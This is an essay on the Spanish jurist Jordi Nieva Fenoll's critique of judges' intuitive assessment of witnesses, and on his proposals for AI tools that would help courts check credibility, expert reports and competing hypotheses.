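# Jordi Nieva Fenoll on using AI to assess evidence and witness credibility

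## Before AI: the case against judging witnesses by intuition

Jordi Nieva Fenoll, who signs his later work Nieva-Fenoll, is professor of procedural law at the University of Barcelona. Procedural law governs how a court runs a case, including how it establishes what happened. His *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* (2018) was an early book on AI in the courts, and he has continued to write on the subject. Canosa Suárez (2026) reviews his recent book on the trial of the future in *Hacia el proceso judicial del siglo XXII, de Jordi Nieva Fenoll*, and describes the book's central question as how to reform trials so that technology improves judges' reasoning, rather than whether AI will replace judges.

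Nieva Fenoll had worried about how judges assess witnesses for a decade before he wrote about software. He argued that they rely largely on intuition, and that respectable legal terms hide how little that intuition is worth. His later answer to whether an algorithm could weigh evidence or detect a lie depends on this argument, because he compares the algorithm with a judge.

### How a Spanish court finds facts

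For centuries, European judges trained in Roman and canon law counted evidence more than they weighed it. A confession, a public document, two witnesses or the judge's own direct knowledge amounted to full proof. Nieva-Fenoll tells this history in *¿Estándares de prueba?* (2025). Modern Spanish law relies instead on free evaluation of evidence, in which the judge weighs everything by reason and experience, under criteria the law calls "sana crítica", or sound judgment.

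A second principle, immediacy ("inmediación"), requires the judge who decides the case to see and hear the witnesses in person. Spanish laws had barred judges from leaving the questioning of witnesses to clerks since about 1500, but the judge's presence in civil cases became standard practice only with the procedural code of 2000. The court also needs a standard of proof, the degree of support a factual claim must have before the court may accept it. The standard is "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal trials and roughly "more likely than not" in civil ones.

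Free evaluation and immediacy cause trouble when they combine. The trial judge may weigh a witness freely and is the only judge who saw that witness, so a higher court has an excuse to leave the finding alone. In *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, an article that shares its title with his 2018 book, Nieva-Fenoll (2022) complained that some courts treat immediacy almost as a magic wand.

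### The work of 2007 to 2013

*Enjuiciamiento prima facie* ("Judging at first sight", 2007) is, according to its subtitle, an approach to the psychological element in judicial decisions. Part of it concerns a Roman procedure for settling small or urgent disputes after a superficial look. Nieva-Fenoll later wrote that judges in ordinary trials also weigh the evidence at meteoric speed, however long the case drags on. He says in *Oralidad e inmediacion en la prueba* (2011) that he was also publishing on the problems of oral procedure in 2007. Other Spanish jurists were taking up the psychology of judging too. *The influence of cognitive biases in the judicial decisions* (Muñoz Aranguren, 2011) covered several of the same errors and added group bias, giving as an example the special standing of reports by experts who are civil servants.

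*La valoración de la prueba* ("The evaluation of evidence", 2010) unusually defined its subject as perceiving the results of the evidence, on the grounds that nobody perceives what they cannot interpret. A judge who reads a chat log between teenagers without knowing how teenagers write misses what it means. Each kind of evidence therefore needs its own science. For witnesses, that science is the psychology of testimony, the experimental study of how people perceive, remember and report, and of how well others can judge their statements.

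Two years later, Nieva Fenoll (2012) attacked immediacy itself in *Inmediación y valoración de la prueba*, subtitled "the return of irrationality". He pointed out that legislators had fought to have judges present when evidence was heard so that they would evaluate it properly, but judges then used their presence as a reason not to explain their evaluation. He saw the same evasion in the old system of fixed values, which judges had applied mechanically to avoid thinking about the evidence. In his view, a conclusion that a judge cannot explain has no place in the judgment.

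He did not want judges to leave the room. A judge who is present can ask about doubtful points, and for Nieva Fenoll that is where the usefulness of immediacy ends. Sweating, hesitating, touching the face or looking away tells the judge nothing about truthfulness, that is, whether the witness is in fact telling the truth. What a judge can examine is credibility, the objective reasons for believing the statement. He proposed four things to look at:

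- whether the account is internally coherent
- whether the witness can describe the setting in which the events took place
- whether other evidence supports the account at its edges
- whether the witness slips in remarks that add no information and serve only to make the listener believe

He warned against applying these literally. Experts routinely praise their own work without being less credible, and a crime victim may remember the surroundings badly because the crime took all their attention.

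In *La duda en el proceso penal* ("Doubt in criminal proceedings", 2013), Nieva Fenoll turned from the witness to the accused. He restates the book's main thesis in *La razón de ser de la presunción de inocencia* (2016), which is that people start from a social prejudice of guilt. They believe bad rumours more readily than good ones, they copy the beliefs of those around them, and centuries of inquisitorial trials taught them that anyone under investigation ends up convicted. He notes that several European languages have a version of "no smoke without fire", and he could offer no proverb for the opposite view. González Lagier, in *Presunción de inocencia, verdad y objetividad*, describes the presumption of innocence in the usual way, as a constitutional guarantee meant to minimise the risk of convicting an innocent person. Nieva Fenoll treats it as a way to correct the judge's own prejudice,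 needed from the first hearing onwards. He also argued in the 2013 book that judges always have some doubt, and that they convict when guilt seems the more probable story and the one they can best justify in writing.

### Four shortcuts and the errors they produce

The fullest open statement of the argument came much later, in Nieva-Fenoll's *Los sesgos cognitivos y la prueba* (2025), which sets out to take apart the "experience" that free evaluation relies on. English jurors judged by the best of their knowledge, French jurors by "intime conviction", and Spanish judges by sound judgment. Nieva-Fenoll thinks these phrases all refer to the same thing, the judge's general knowledge, with intuition filling the gaps.

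Nieva Fenoll explains intuition using the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began studying heuristics in the 1970s. Heuristics are mental shortcuts for deciding quickly under uncertainty, and cognitive biases are systematic errors that these shortcuts produce.

Nieva Fenoll describes representativeness as deciding based on what has worked before, for oneself or for others. It produces the "makes sense" bias, in which a story seems true because it fits what the listener already believed. In court, a judge hears a few facts at the start, recognises a familiar type of case and believes the party whose version matches it.

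The availability heuristic makes whatever comes to mind most easily seem frequent, which is why people fear planes more than cars. It is linked to a bias towards whichever thought takes the least effort. Nieva-Fenoll gives the example of a judge who grants pre-trial release to a suspect from a vulnerable group, who then kills someone. That judge, and colleagues who saw the news, may start detaining similar people who have done nothing. Nieva-Fenoll sees confirmation in Argentine figures, which show that the most vulnerable groups have the highest rates of pre-trial detention. But the figures also have several other possible explanations, including poverty and poor legal representation.

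With anchoring and adjustment, a person forms an early opinion and interprets later information to suit it. Confirmation bias follows, and contrary evidence starts to look like support. The person also comes to believe that everyone else would have reached the same view, which is egocentric bias, and, in a kind of hindsight, forgets whatever did not fit. Nieva Fenoll sees this pattern in appeal courts that repeat the trial judge's findings without adding a reason and cite immediacy as their excuse.

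The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge by emotion. A witness who speaks in the judge's own register or has a pleasant smile seems more credible for reasons unrelated to the facts. Nieva-Fenoll connects this with positivity bias, the tendency to remember pleasant things better, and thinks an advocate who appeals to a judge's personal sense of what is good has nearly won the factual argument too.

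These courtroom examples are his own illustrations, not results from experiments on judges, and some of his definitions are loose. Tversky and Kahneman used "representativeness" to mean judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a type, and the classic anchoring experiments showed that a starting number pulls later estimates towards it. He uses "anchoring" to mean something closer to stubbornness of belief. That stubbornness is real, so his general argument still holds. But he also wants litigants to appeal on the ground of bias, and an appeal court would need more precise definitions.

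### What he would change

His first remedy is for judges and lawyers to study cognitive psychology. He even says that knowing about these errors is the only way to prevent them. This is probably the weakest part of his programme, because few measures reliably reduce biases, and people who can name the biases still commit the errors.

The duty to give reasons is a stronger safeguard. Under Nieva-Fenoll's proposal, a judge would have to explain why one witness is more credible than another. It would not be enough to say that a witness was emphatic, because emphasis is rhetoric, or coherent, because coherence may only show that someone rehearsed the witness. The losing party can appeal if the reasons are missing, and the appeal court can examine any reasons given, including what they omit, for signs that the judge relied on a mental shortcut. Nieva-Fenoll would eventually make demonstrable bias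 a separate ground of appeal. He would also have judges interrupt advocates who try to induce bias, as a good interviewer interrupts a politician.

The last and most radical change Nieva Fenoll proposes is to let judges say that nobody can know whether a witness lied. They could say so when the statement has no corroboration from independent evidence and there is no objective reason to disbelieve it, such as distance or bad light. He thinks courts already refuse to decide, though they supposedly may not, when they dismiss a civil claim or acquit a defendant, because dismissal leaves things as they were and acquittal leaves an innocent person innocent.

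This approach is harder to defend when the only witness to a crime is also the victim. The Spanish Supreme Court has tried to guide judges in such cases with criteria that, in Nieva Fenoll's summary, require a coherent account and no ulterior motive for testifying. If judges must look for independent support and treat truthfulness as unknowable without it, some cases that now end in conviction would end in acquittal, though he does not estimate how many. Anyone who rejects his position will probably do so because of these cases rather than the psychology.

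### How well people detect lies

In Berlin in 1901, the criminal lawyer Franz von Liszt let students stage a quarrel in his seminar that ended with a revolver going off. The others then had to report what they had seen. According to Hugo Münsterberg's *On the Witness Stand* (1908), 26% of the statements in the best account were false, and 80% in the worst. In a January 1902 article, von Liszt asked what would become of criminal justice if science undermined faith in its most valued evidence, the testimony of unsuspicious eyewitnesses. He advised judges to seek help from psychologists. Nieva-Fenoll laments that hardly anyone took the advice.

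Von Liszt's experiment in Berlin showed that honest students could misremember events, which is a reason to look for corroboration even when nobody is lying. It did not test whether a listener can spot a liar, so it does not quite settle the dispute over intuition.

Later research tested that. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the standard meta-analysis, by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, pooled the judgments of 24,483 people. They told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so part of their apparent skill was a tendency to believe people. Professionals such as police officers were no more accurate than anyone else, and people were less accurate when they could only watch the speaker than when they could listen.

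In 2020, Vincent Denault and colleagues published *The Analysis of Nonverbal Communication*, a statement signed by 51 specialists. According to Nieva-Fenoll, it confirmed that nobody can detect lies through nonverbal communication and denounced the pseudoscience behind claims to the contrary. He adds that judges and police around the world still believe lies can be detected this way, though they especially should know better.

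Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used short statements by strangers, with little at stake and no case file to check them against. A trial judge usually has documents, other witnesses and time. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often courts get the facts wrong overall, but it does show that watching the witness adds almost nothing to the accuracy of the judgment.

### What immediacy is for

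William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended oral testimony on the grounds that hardly anyone dares to lie in public and that open questioning brings out the truth. Jeremy Bentham agreed, and even suggested that witnesses rate the strength of their own belief from 1 to 10, believing that a judge could have no better guide. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore later called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented" for discovering truth. Nieva-Fenoll calls the assumptions behind this classical defence scientifically false, and Bentham's scale absurd. He is especially hard on Bentham because he admires him for demolishing the fixed values that the old law assigned to evidence, yet Bentham replaced them with the judge's instinct.

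Spanish and European courts defend immediacy on partly different grounds. After a trial judge acquitted a man, the provincial court in A Coruña watched the recording of the trial, reassessed the testimony and convicted him without a new hearing. In 2010 the Spanish Constitutional Court found that this breached his right to a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled similarly since *Ekbatani v. Sweden* (1988), and did so again in *Lacadena Calero v. Spain* (2011), where Spain's Supreme Court had inferred fraudulent intent from the established facts without hearing the accused. Nieva Fenoll cites these rulings as examples of overvaluing immediacy. He argues that a written or filmed record of the questions and answers contains everything a court can legitimately assess, so an appeal court can assess it too.

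Nieva Fenoll is right about credibility but too quick to criticise the rulings. The Constitutional Court said that judges who had not held a hearing could not reassess credibility, and the research on demeanour undercuts that. But the Strasbourg court also objected that the accused had no chance to explain to the judges who convicted him why he denied the intent. A court could accept that demeanour reveals nothing about credibility and still hold that an acquitted person should not be convicted on appeal without speaking to the judges who decide. Nieva Fenoll, who wrote a book against the prejudice of guilt, has every reason to want that protection. His complaint is much stronger when a convicted person appeals and the higher court answers that it did not see the witnesses.

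Nieva-Fenoll believes that most jurists still trust immediacy but that their number is shrinking, and he cites a Supreme Court ruling of October 2021 as a sign that the case law has begun to shift. His own view has since hardened, and in *¿Tiene aún sentido el proceso penal?* (2025) he treats traditional courtroom questioning as scientifically discredited.

### Distrusting demeanour or abolishing intuition

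The 2025 article on biases goes beyond distrust of demeanour and calls for a "cancellation" of intuition at every stage, from deciding which evidence to admit to drawing the final conclusions. The evidence on lie detection does not support so broad a demand, because it concerns only one task at which people are bad. Nieva Fenoll himself wrote in 2012 that decisions made by intuitive shortcuts are very probably right most of the time. A judge also needs a hunch about what might have happened in order to know which questions to ask.

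Whether science has a replacement ready is also less clear than he suggests. In 2012 he said that internal coherence makes a statement much more credible, but by 2025 he was saying it might be a sign of rehearsal. Both can be true, which makes the test hard for a judge to apply. Criteria about the content of a statement can also be folk psychology. *Los conocimientos de la psicología más allá de la prueba pericial*, a study of psychology in the courts, argues that Spanish courts rely on common-sense beliefs that science has not validated, and its examples include the Supreme Court's guidance on the credibility of victims.

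Nieva Fenoll's remaining argument, that judges have a duty to give reasons, hardly depends on the psychology. He grounds the duty in democracy, where authorities, including judges, must explain their decisions. Written reasons let an appeal court reject a finding based on "I could see that he was lying", but they cannot show how the judge really decided. Nieva Fenoll acknowledged this in 2016, when he observed that judges normally tend to decide whatever they feel able to justify.

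## 2018 to 2022: what software could check in testimony, documents and expert reports

In his 2022 article, Nieva-Fenoll observed that lawyers often find a judge's conclusion convincing but cannot say precisely why, and that a programmer would need those reasons stated. Judges must state the same kind of reasons when they explain why they believe a witness. He compared judges with doctors, who once trusted their "clinical eye" and now order diagnostic tests. The software he proposed between 2018 and 2022 was meant to give judges a comparable aid.

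### Witnesses in the 2018 book

In Chapter IV of *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial*, about twenty pages long, Nieva-Fenoll treats people's statements, documents and expert reports separately. He kept that division in the revised Brazilian edition, *Inteligência artificial e processo judicial* (Nieva-Fenoll, 2025). In *Recesiones bibliográficas*, the Chilean lawyer Onfray Vivanco (2019) summarises the chapter's starting point, which is that software fits most easily into the old system in which the law fixed the value of each kind of evidence. It fits free evaluation less well, but some of what a judge weighs is still objective enough to use.

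For a witness, that mainly means the conditions in which they saw the events. The book's example is ADVOKATE, a Scottish program for assessing eyewitnesses. Nagni (2021), writing on AI in Italian criminal trials, traces its origins to the English Turnbull guidelines of 1977 on mistaken identification. ADVOKATE covers the witness's age and mental condition, the visibility, the distance, how long the observation lasted and whether the witness already knew the person they saw.

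Bromby and Hall (2010) describe how they built the program. They drew on court cases, legal and psychological research and interviews with experts. They wrote the fixed rules as a graph of linked decisions, and handled the points that call for discretion with a method derived from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. They then put a prototype online for forensic experts, lawyers and police, and refined it using their comments. Such comments can show that professionals find a program sensible, but not that its users judge witnesses more accurately, which would require cases where somebody knows what happened.

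A deeper difficulty is that averages may not describe an individual witness. Nagni gives the example of the gun effect, in which many people facing a weapon watch it and remember the attacker's face badly, though a particular victim may have stared at the face. Memory also fades at different rates in different people, so nobody can set a standard amount of credibility that a witness loses per month. Nieva-Fenoll raises the same concern in his book, and Onfray Vivanco reports the book's warning that statistics must not replace the facts of the case.

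The book also discusses the four criteria of credibility from Nieva-Fenoll's earlier work, including coherence and opportunistic remarks. According to Onfray Vivanco, these criteria might eventually be written into an algorithm, though not easily.

Nieva-Fenoll was more confident about checking the questions. In a passage that Onfray Vivanco quotes, he wrote that AI could be "very efficient" at deciding which questions to admit, with the aim of keeping them neutral. If a lawyer asks "What colour was the knife?" before anyone has mentioned a knife, the question supplies a fact that the witness may then repeat as a memory. Software can compare the wording with the testimony so far and flag the assumption. This is one of the best uses in the chapter, because everyone in the room can read the flagged question and judge whether the objection is right. Current language models can do this without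 a programmed list of forbidden phrases.

The chapter's pages on neuroscience deserve more caution. Onfray Vivanco mentions two techniques for detecting honesty: the P300 wave, an electrical response of the brain to something it recognises, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. But a bystander may also recognise the murder weapon, so recognition does not prove guilt. Nagni points out that fMRI has not become a proven indicator of false statements. Honest mistakes are also a large part of what courts have to worry about, and Nagni adds that no scan reveals a false memory the witness sincerely believes.

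### Documents and expert reports

In discussing documents, the book distinguishes between knowing what a text literally says and understanding what it means. Onfray Vivanco quotes Nieva-Fenoll as saying that understanding needs a human being, though AI can help. In 2021 Nagni described how it might help. Software could check whether a document fits the time and place it is supposed to come from, and compare vocabulary to narrow down who wrote it. But like an automatic translator, it would be unable to tell a serious promise from a joke.

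This part of the argument is now largely out of date. Language models can explain irony, slang and the conventions of a trade, and they can read a case file far faster than a judge can. A judge puzzled by teenagers' chat messages, Nieva-Fenoll's own example from 2010, could get a useful explanation from a model. The argument still holds where two friends have given a phrase a private meaning that appears nowhere in the file. Neither the judge nor the model can recover that meaning from the text, so the court has to ask the friends.

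With expert reports, the judge must assess someone who knows more about the subject than the judge does, and one way to do this is to look at the expert's record. Nieva-Fenoll hoped that software could expose merits that exist only on paper, much as universities use programs to detect plagiarism. Onfray Vivanco adds that assessing a CV takes more than objective data. Software can easily count publications, but an expert who publishes a lot of poor work will score well on that measure.

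The other way is to examine the method, and here the book turned to the United States. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court refused to admit a test that used the accused's blood pressure to find out whether he was telling the truth, because scientists had not generally accepted it. The American law on scientific evidence thus began with a lie detector. The Supreme Court replaced general acceptance as the sole test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and Nagni reduces its criteria to five questions:

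- Does the method survive empirical testing?
- Have other experts reviewed and published it?
- What is its error rate?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Does the scientific community accept it?

Software can check parts of these criteria, such as whether an error rate has been published, but it is harder to know whether that rate applies to the case in hand. Nagni also credits the book with a longer list of thirteen criteria. Nagni's summary of that list links sensitivity to false positives and specificity to false negatives, which reverses the usual pairing: a test with low sensitivity misses real cases, and one with low specificity raises false alarms. A court whose software contained this mistake would misread the error rates of every expert who reported them.

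Nieva-Fenoll's most practical suggestion was a modest one about expert reports. In a passage from the book that Onfray Vivanco quotes, he said that a well-configured tool could find miscalculations, disproportionate measurements and conclusions that do not match the expert's own data. A judge would struggle to spot these, but can check them with the expert once they have been pointed out. By 2022, Nieva-Fenoll was describing agreement with an expert, even under the *Daubert* criteria, as almost "a matter of faith". Checking the arithmetic reduces how much the judge has to take on trust, but does not eliminate it.

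### The guided checklist of 2022

The 2022 article has the clearest design for assessing witnesses. Nieva-Fenoll proposed a tool that covers eight factors: distance, light, substances the witness had taken, stress, possible motives to lie, corroboration, internal coherence and opportunistic remarks. He thought motives would be harder to assess than viewing conditions.

The judge enters an assessment of each matter. The software responds with alerts and may then help the judge write the reasons. It does not forecast the witness's credibility, and the result remains the judge's own work, guided by the tool. Nieva-Fenoll chose this design to avoid, at least in part, the errors already found in software that predicts reoffending.

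In an invented example, a woman waiting for a night bus says she saw the defendant run out of a pharmacy just after a robbery. The wording of the alerts is also invented, and only the eight factors come from the article.

| Factor | The judge's entry | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 35 metres | Did anyone measure it? |
| Light | One street lamp, behind the man | Was his face in shadow? |
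| Substances | Two glasses of wine | When did she drink them? |
| Stress | Breaking glass frightened her | Where was she looking at that moment? |
| Motive to lie | The defendant owes her brother money | A motive does not prove a lie. Does other evidence support her? |
| Corroboration | Her travel card places her at the stop | This confirms where she was, not whom she saw. |
| Internal coherence | No contradictions | How often has she told the story, and to whom? |
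| Opportunistic remarks | "I never forget a face" | Did she volunteer this, or did a lawyer ask if she was sure? |

The judge might conclude that the woman was at the stop and saw a man running, but that her identification of the defendant needs further support. The software could use the entries to draft a paragraph stating that conclusion, but it would not give her a credibility score such as 62%.

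The alert about corroboration matters most in this example. Without it, a judge who liked the witness could write that her account was coherent and that her travel card corroborated it. Both statements would be true, and the reader might not notice that nothing corroborated the identification.

A printed form could ask the same eight questions, but a language model could also compare the woman's testimony with her earlier statements in the file and find that she told the police she was 60 metres away. The model could make up such a discrepancy, so each alert would have to link to the passage it relies on.

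### Credibility and truthfulness

Nieva-Fenoll limited the checklist to credibility because he thought the psychology of testimony was producing increasingly reliable criteria for it. He called truthfulness the next frontier, which science might reach some day, but said that for now it remained too much a matter of intuition. The 2018 book had made the same point. In a passage that Onfray Vivanco quotes, he wrote that we can be sure that two and two make four, but we cannot usually know for certain whether a witness has lied.

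In the pharmacy case, the woman could have had a perfect view from five metres and still have named the wrong man to help her brother, or she could have made an honest mistake in bad light. The viewing conditions only help in judging whether she made an honest mistake.

Although the tool gives no verdict on truthfulness, two of the eight entries on its list prompt the judge to form one. A motive to lie and a remark designed to win belief matter mainly because they suggest that the witness may be lying. The opportunistic remark is the weaker sign of lying, because honest people also try to sound convincing when a lawyer doubts them. Nagni notes that such comments often arise naturally from the questioning.

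### Machines as lie detectors

Researchers have tried to train computers to detect lies directly. In *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*, Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2015) used 121 video clips from real trials. Their system analysed the speakers' words and gestures and was between 60% and 75% accurate, which is better than most people. But the researchers relied on trial outcomes, including verdicts and later exonerations, to label which speakers had lied. If a court had wrongly disbelieved an honest defendant, the system was trained to treat that defendant's truthful testimony as a lie.

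Researchers avoid this problem in the laboratory by telling people when to lie, but then they must ask whether the result holds elsewhere. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on written opinions, memories and plans. It did well on the kinds of statement it had trained on, but when they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, its performance fell to roughly chance. It had learned how people lie about a particular subject in a particular experiment, while the subjects that come before a court change every day.

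General-purpose models need no such training, but they can have their own biases. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), David Markowitz and Timothy Levine ran twelve experiments in which AI models judged recordings of people, using more than 19,000 simulated judges. In one experiment, the AI judged most statements to be lies, so it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the true statements. If half the statements are lies, that is an overall accuracy of about 53%, almost the same as the human result in the 2006 meta-analysis. When people talked about their friends, however, the AI tended to believe them. Newer models may well do better, but a court would need evidence of their accuracy on testimony similar to that in its own case.

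Even a much better tool would wrongly flag many honest witnesses. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 witnesses lie, and that a tool is right 80% of the time about both liars and honest witnesses. It would flag 160 of the 200 liars, but also 160 of the 800 honest witnesses. A flagged witness would therefore be as likely to be honest as lying, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 80%.

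With the same share of liars, the tool would have to be right about 98.7% of the time for 95% of the people it flagged to be lying. If only 50 of the 1,000 witnesses lied, a tool that was right 80% of the time would flag 40 liars and 190 honest people. Nobody knows the true share of liars in any court, so nobody can tell a judge how likely a flagged witness is to be lying.

The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that the witness is lying from 20% to 50%, a bigger improvement than watching the witness's face provides. A detective could reasonably treat it as a reason to look for more evidence, but it becomes a problem when a judge treats it as a finding. Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, found that people normally hesitate to accuse others of lying, but that those who asked for an algorithm's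 prediction consistently relied on it to accuse. Given this result, Nieva-Fenoll's decision to leave out any credibility forecast seems wise.

### When coherence counts against a witness

Nieva-Fenoll's checklist includes internal coherence as a factor, though he later warned about rehearsed witnesses. Software would need an explicit rule for whether a flawless account makes a witness more credible, which a judge can leave vague.

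Coherence helps only if honest witnesses are coherent more often than dishonest ones. A prepared liar may have no contradictions, while an honest witness telling the story for the first time hesitates and corrects herself. Nagni similarly observes that a little imprecision can suggest that a statement is spontaneous.

The solution is to treat contradiction and coherence differently. If the woman says at one point that the man wore a helmet and at another that she saw his hair, at least one statement needs explaining, whether she is lying or confused. If she never contradicts herself, the judge has learned little. The checklist should therefore include questions about contradictions on points that matter, but no credit for fluency. Software can alert the judge to a contradiction in one sentence. A numerical score would require deciding whether coherence counts for or against her before anyone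 knew which was right.

### The judge who fills in the form

The comparison with medicine has an important limit, because a laboratory measures a patient's blood sugar regardless of what the doctor suspects, while the judge decides what to enter in the guided checklist. A judge who already believes the woman may enter "fairly close" for 35 metres and "adequate" for one street lamp, and the software will then produce careful reasons based on those entries.

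Checklists for witnesses are much older than computers, and so is the risk that prejudice will affect how they are used. In a footnote, Nieva-Fenoll quotes the *Partidas*, a medieval Castilian code under which judges were to ask witnesses for the year, month, day and place of the events. If a witness was a "vile and suspicious" man, the judge should also ask whether it had been cloudy or sunny and what people had been wearing. A witness of good reputation did not have to answer these. The questions were sensible, but who had to answer them depended on the judge's prejudice.

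Research suggests that a checklist would help with only part of the problem. According to the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Testimony evaluation*, people who assess identifications by others show biases and also fail to apply relevant knowledge. The research concerns jurors, but judges may well share both failings. An alert about shadows or alcohol supplies the missing knowledge but does much less about bias, because a person can read the warning and decide that it does not apply.

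The software should therefore require the same entries for every witness, with figures where they exist, since "35 metres" is harder to distort than "fairly close". The judge should complete the entries before drafting a conclusion, and the parties should be able to see and dispute them before judgment. These safeguards would leave a record that the losing side could challenge on appeal, though they would not make a prejudiced judge impartial.

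The form would also leave out some things that judges now write down. Nieva-Fenoll quotes a trial court that praised three people for their "visible sincerity" and mentioned how tired they looked after hours of questions. The form has no entry for looking sincere. A judge could still be influenced by how sincere someone looked, but would then have to justify the result by citing distances, light and corroboration.

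That is an improvement only if the justification can fail. If judges tend to decide whatever they feel able to justify, software that drafts reasons gives them more decisions to choose from. If it includes only the entries that support the judge's conclusion, an intuitive decision will just be better written. The software should therefore include every unfavourable entry in the draft and require the judge to respond to each one.

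## 2018 to 2022: competing hypotheses, standards of proof and the limits of automation

A judge who already has a theory of the case can fill in the guided checklist to suit it. The second tool that Nieva-Fenoll proposed in 2022 would be used earlier, while the judge is still working out what might have happened. The judge would enter the evidence, and the software would generate several accounts that could explain it. Nieva-Fenoll argued that trials traditionally revolve around a single hypothesis, which everyone tries to confirm or refute, and that this invites confirmation bias. Software would probably produce more alternatives than a judge relying only on imagination and the parties' accounts.

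### Three accounts of an empty safe

In an invented case, a restaurant owner reports that €4,000 has gone from the safe. The safe's log shows that someone opened it with the night manager's code at 23:40 on Friday. On Monday the manager paid €3,000 into her bank account, and the prosecutor has charged her with theft. The software might propose these accounts:

| Account | What else should be true | Evidence to ask for |
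|---|---|---|
| The manager took the money | She was there at 23:40, and the €3,000 has no innocent source | Her phone's location, her bank records |
| A colleague used her code | Someone else knew the code | The staff rota, the safe's log for her days off |
| The owner had already removed the money | The cash left the safe before Friday night | The till records, the owner's own accounts |

Friday's log entry fits all three accounts, because the manager may have been putting away the evening's takings. The deposit fits the first account best, but it would be much weaker evidence if she had just sold a motorbike. The most useful evidence might be the log for a week when she was abroad, because if her code was used then, someone else knew it. A judge who considered only whether she did it would have little reason to ask for that log.

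Nieva-Fenoll wanted the hypotheses to guide the parties as well as the judge. That is sensible, because a judge who pursued a theory neither side had raised could look like a second prosecutor. If both sides see the hypotheses before the court decides which evidence to admit, the defence can ask for the log itself.

### What ALIBI did

Nieva-Fenoll cited a program called ALIBI as a precedent. He wrote that such software had so far given lawyers lines of defence for constructing their clients' alibis. His reference is a 2009 survey of computer tools for legal evidence by Ephraim Nissan, who had helped build ALIBI in the late 1980s.

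ALIBI was a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions that leads to a goal. It took a simple accusation and separated the suspect's physical actions from the intentions that the accusation added. It then looked for another plan that would explain the same actions with less guilt or none. For instance, a man who carried a television out of a burning shop may have been stealing it or saving it from the fire.

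ALIBI is therefore a precedent for generating rival accounts. But it was a research prototype, and Nieva-Fenoll names no lawyer or case that used it, so his remark is more safely read as describing what the program could do. It also produced only innocent explanations, and these only had to fit the accusation. A judge needs incriminating accounts as well, and has to test each account against all the evidence.

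### When one account is good enough

A court with three accounts still has to decide when it may accept one of them. Nieva-Fenoll complained that lawyers treat standards of proof as magic formulas, although judges very often apply them by intuition. He thought the legal philosopher Jordi Ferrer Beltrán offered the most refined version in *Prueba sin convicción* ("Proof without conviction", 2021). Ferrer Beltrán does not want the result to depend on how convinced the judge feels.

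His account relies on inductive probability. A hypothesis gains support as it survives tests and the court eliminates its rivals, and nobody assigns it a percentage. In his best-known formula for criminal cases, the charge must explain the evidence coherently, and its predictions about further evidence must have come true. The court must also have refuted every other plausible explanation compatible with innocence.

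In the safe example, the court therefore cannot convict the manager while the second account remains untested, however certain the judge feels. If the rota rules out every colleague and the till records show that the cash was there on Friday afternoon, the second and third accounts fail. The judge can write down why, and an appeal court can check each step. Nieva-Fenoll thought software could make standards of proof less subjective in this way. He thought the standards were mainly useful for guiding which evidence to admit and how to test it, and a longer list of hypotheses improves that guidance.

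Some subjectivity remains, because somebody has to decide which accounts, such as a burglar having guessed the code, are plausible enough to need refuting. A current language model could produce fifty such accounts in a minute, and if the prosecution had to refute them all, no court would convict anyone.

Barona Vilar, in *El dilema del razonamiento, motivación y decisión judicial algorítmica (IA)*, asks whether AI could even set the criteria for reasonable doubt and, if so, whether a judge could give reasons for departing from the result. She doubts that such criteria could ever replace the judge's own assessment of whether evidence is credible or authentic.

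Better software would also not settle how much proof a conviction should require. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court does the least expected harm by convicting only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to 67%. Old judgments might show which ratio courts have tended to apply, but not which one they should apply. Ferrer Beltrán avoids percentages, but whoever sets his standards must still choose how thoroughly a court has to rule out competing hypotheses.

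### Limits that technology has overtaken

Nieva-Fenoll began his 2022 article by asking why AI had achieved so little in the courts. He blamed poorly directed investment, the difficulty lawyers and programmers have understanding each other, and a technological standstill whose causes he found unclear. The article appeared in May 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. To his credit, he had meant his warnings for when progress resumed, and had noted that software for drafting legal arguments might become common much sooner than expected.

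Jurists also no longer have to spell out their criteria for programmers, because language models learn from examples. The difficulty now arises in the courtroom, where a model can generate fluent reasons for favouring one account of the empty safe that don't show how it produced its answer. Nieva-Fenoll makes much the same complaint about judges.

Martín Diz (2024), in *Justicia Híbrida*, argues that a court must tell the parties when it uses such a tool and explain how the tool works, including its data and possibly its algorithms. Otherwise they cannot defend themselves against the result. With a large language model, the defence would learn very little from the code alone and more from the exact instructions the court gave the model, the full answer and the passages in the case file that support that answer.

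Nieva-Fenoll's claim about creativity has held up least well. He wrote that people can improvise, whereas AI always relies on existing data, so a hypothesis generator could remain limited to stories from the past. Barona Vilar also held that machines had so far not matched human creativity.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July an AI model had also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A system that can produce such results can also suggest an explanation for an empty safe, even if no earlier judgment contains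 that explanation.

### Errors that nobody has found

Tao also noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, and anyone can do so with algebra. Nobody can check a verdict this way, which is why the most serious limit in the 2022 article still applies.

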